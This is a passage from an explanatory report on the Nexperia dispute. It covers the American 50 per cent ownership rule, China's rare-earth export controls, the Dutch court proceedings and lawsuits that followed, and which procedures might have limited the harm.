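The 50 per cent test adds up the shares of all listed owners and applies at each level of ownership. In BIS's example, listed company A owns 35 per cent of company C, and listed company B owns 15 per cent. Together they hold 50 per cent, so the restrictions cover C. If C owns half of company D, the restrictions also cover D.

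A and B's combined economic stake in D is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, and another half-owned tier would reduce it to 12.5 per cent. The rule would still apply, because BIS tests each link separately. But if B sold one per cent of C, the listed owners would hold 49 per cent, and both C and D would fall outside the rule. BIS discourages such sales but does not forbid them, by treating a large minority stake as a warning sign that calls for further checks.

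C is also subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners. If A needs a licence for every American item and B needs one only for items on the control list, C needs a licence for every American item, even if A is the smaller shareholder.

This test is precise but hard to apply. Before the rule, an exporter could search a government list for the buyer's name. BIS acknowledged that the list would no longer be complete and that ownership records are poor in some countries. An exporter who cannot work out a buyer's ownership must resolve the doubt, find an exception or apply for a licence, and exporters are liable even for honest mistakes. China's commerce ministry said the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies, yet BIS expected only about 245 extra licence applications a year. If both estimates are roughly right, most sellers would probably have dropped such customers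 instead of applying, since officials presume that they will deny licences for companies owned by many of the listed parties.

China's rare-earth rule, the ministry's Announcement No. 61, required a Chinese licence for certain foreign-made goods, such as magnets, if listed rare earths from China made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A German company shipping $10,000 worth of magnets to Ohio would have needed a licence if they contained $10 of Chinese dysprosium. The usual American threshold for US content in foreign goods is 25 per cent, 250 times as high. Heat-resistant magnets often contain a few per cent of dysprosium or terbium by weight, so the Chinese rule would have covered nearly all of those made with Chinese supplies.

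A second trigger covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much like the American foreign direct product rule. The ministry also copied BIS's ownership test, saying it would in principle refuse licences to companies on its own restricted lists and to their half-owned subsidiaries. The content threshold was due to apply from 1 December 2025, but the truce stopped it before any exporter had to use it.

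Both definitions were clear about Nexperia and magnets. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, so the subsidiary rule would have covered Nexperia whether the ownership threshold was 50 or 90 per cent. Better drafting would not have kept Nexperia out of the dispute, though it could have spared other companies a good deal of paperwork.

### What a challenge could achieve

A subsidiary covered by the American rule could ask the committee in charge of the Entity List to exclude it from its owner's entry. The subsidiary had to show that it posed no significant risk of passing goods to the owner, and the committee had to approve the request unanimously, as it does for removals from the list. BIS expected 30 such requests a year, plus five for a similar list of military users. The rule was in force for only six weeks, not much longer than the 30 days the committee had to vote on a request.

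The new rule did not cover companies under denial orders, which bar a party from American exports. BIS left them out partly because companies related to a denied party already get notice and a chance to respond under a separate procedure. BIS did not give the subsidiaries of Entity List companies notice or a chance to respond, although nobody had accused most of them of anything.

| Who | Route | How long it took | Result by December 2026 |
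|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted subsidiaries | Request for exclusion from the owner's entry | Rule in force for six weeks | BIS suspended the rule for everyone |
| Nexperia's directors | Petition to the Enterprise Chamber | Same day | Zhang suspended, shares under an administrator |
| Wingtech's side | Opposition in the same court | Over four months | Measures upheld, investigation ordered |
| Wingtech | Objection to the minister's order | Order in force for 50 days | Minister suspended it after talks with China |
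| Wingtech | Damages claim in China | No trial yet | Assets frozen |
| Nexperia | Damages claim in Amsterdam | Begun in November 2026 | Undecided |

The Dutch court's speed helped Wingtech much less than the other side. *Nexperia*, a Dutch lawyer's account (Hennis, 2025), says that the judges granted immediate relief without a prior hearing, for the first time in the court's history, whereas DutchNews.nl describes a closed hearing. Wingtech did not get a full ruling until 11 February 2026. According to Bits&Chips' *Court orders probe into governance at Nexperia*, the judges upheld the measures and ordered an inquiry by two investigators, which they expected to take at least six months.

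In that ruling, the court did not decide whether the minister had been right to intervene. According to the court's summary on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, his order played no part in the decision. The investigators will, however, look at Nexperia's dealings with the ministry. After a year of litigation, there have been several rulings on who should run the company, but none on whether the American, Dutch or Chinese restrictions were justified.

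More lawsuits have followed. In China, Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out what it calls discriminatory Dutch measures (China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). A court in Dongguan has frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). In Amsterdam, Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain. Wingtech rejects the claim.

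On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70 per cent of their value this year (Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). The court-appointed officials are looking for investors in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that they deny planning to divide the company, while Wingtech says they proposed doing so.

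### Who warned whom

Minutes quoted in the Amsterdam court's papers show that US officials warned the Dutch foreign ministry about the subsidiary rule in June 2025. The officials said Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to qualify for an exemption.

Karremans nonetheless told parliament that he had neither taken instructions from any country nor consulted one. He informed partners only after issuing the order. His account is compatible with the minutes, since a minister can know what Washington wants and have his own reasons for doing it. But because his order came one day after the American rule, and a court suspended Zhang the day after that, officials in Beijing had good reason to suspect a joint operation.

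The Dutch government kept the order secret for twelve days because it was commercially sensitive, until others made it public. Its first statement, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), said the step was meant only to correct failings at one company. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs wrote in a later letter that the order required Nexperia's exports to continue. There is no public evidence that anyone in The Hague told Beijing this before the export ban of 4 October.

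By 14 October Dutch and Chinese officials were talking at several levels. Karremans first spoke to China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, on 21 October, 17 days after the ban, and the call settled nothing. China blamed the shortage on Dutch interference in a company's internal affairs. Karremans blamed Nexperia's management for the crisis and replied that governments should use export controls as precisely as possible to stop the spread of dangerous technology.

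The United States and China disagree about whether China gave any warning before the rare-earth controls. China's ministry said it had notified the countries concerned through its bilateral export control dialogues. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that Washington had learned of the controls from public sources and asked for a call, and that China had deferred it. Both governments had reasons to give the accounts they did, and neither published a message that would settle the matter.

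Even the American announcement was confusing. One version of the press release from BIS (2025) said the subsidiary rule would generally take effect 60 days after publication. A later version said it applied immediately, with some exceptions for up to 60 days. An exporter who relied on the first version could have broken the law the next day.

The two Dutch explanations for ending the intervention also differ. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a response to Chinese "goodwill" over chip supplies. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch pause intervention at Nexperia after "constructive talks"* (2025) reports that Karremans said the company no longer showed signs of the behaviour that had prompted his order. If Beijing believed the first explanation, it learned that an export ban could reverse a Dutch decision within seven weeks.

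### What better procedures could have prevented

A 60-day delay before the subsidiary rule took effect would have helped exporters trace their customers' owners, but it would also have given listed companies time to sell their stakes down to 49 per cent. BIS could have limited such sales by delaying the rule only for subsidiaries in allied countries, such as Nexperia.

BIS would have helped more by publishing what a subsidiary in an allied country must do to be exempt from the restrictions on its listed parent, such as appointing independent managers. Nexperia had been in voluntary talks with the Dutch ministry about economic security since late 2023, and could have worked publicly towards meeting those conditions. Wingtech might still have refused to give up control, and the allegations against Zhang would have needed investigation either way.

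A review panel that could hear challenges within five months would have been too slow for carmakers with a few weeks' stock. It could have decided whether Nexperia was likely to pass American goods to Wingtech, but the evidence that Zhang was moving technology out of the company would have counted against an exemption. The panel could have done nothing about China's export ban, because China would not have been a member.

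A crisis desk would have had the best chance of improving matters early. On 30 September The Hague could have told Beijing that the factories would keep running, that exports would continue and that the order was temporary. A Chinese desk could have explained within a working day which chips the ban covered and how to get an exemption. The Chinese ministry announced only on 1 November that it would consider exemptions. The channels and boards that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 would not fill this gap, because the Netherlands belongs to none of them.

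Much of the harm was deliberate, however. The United States meant to cut off Wingtech's subsidiaries, and the Dutch meant to take control away from Zhang. China put pressure on the Dutch government by stopping finished chips that European factories needed at its border, and its rare-earth controls gave it something to trade for the American rule. Clearer messages would not have removed these motives. The truce worked because each government gave up a measure the other opposed.

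Missing procedures account for a smaller share: exporters' confusion about the start date, twelve days of Dutch silence, and perhaps some of the four weeks before China offered exemptions. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that last delay was intentional. In a debate in the Dutch lower house, an MP from the pro-European party Volt accepted that Karremans had needed to intervene but compared him to a driver who had accelerated without updating his satnav.

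The most lasting damage is the split between Nexperia's European and Chinese halves, which fits neither category. Sterling and Meijer reported in February 2026 that carmakers were still short of chips, although all three governments had withdrawn or suspended their measures. The two halves had stopped working together. Nexperia accuses its Chinese units of misusing company seals and opening unauthorised bank accounts, and says Wingtech has ignored its invitations to talk. No government appears to have planned the split, and none can end it by suspending a rule.
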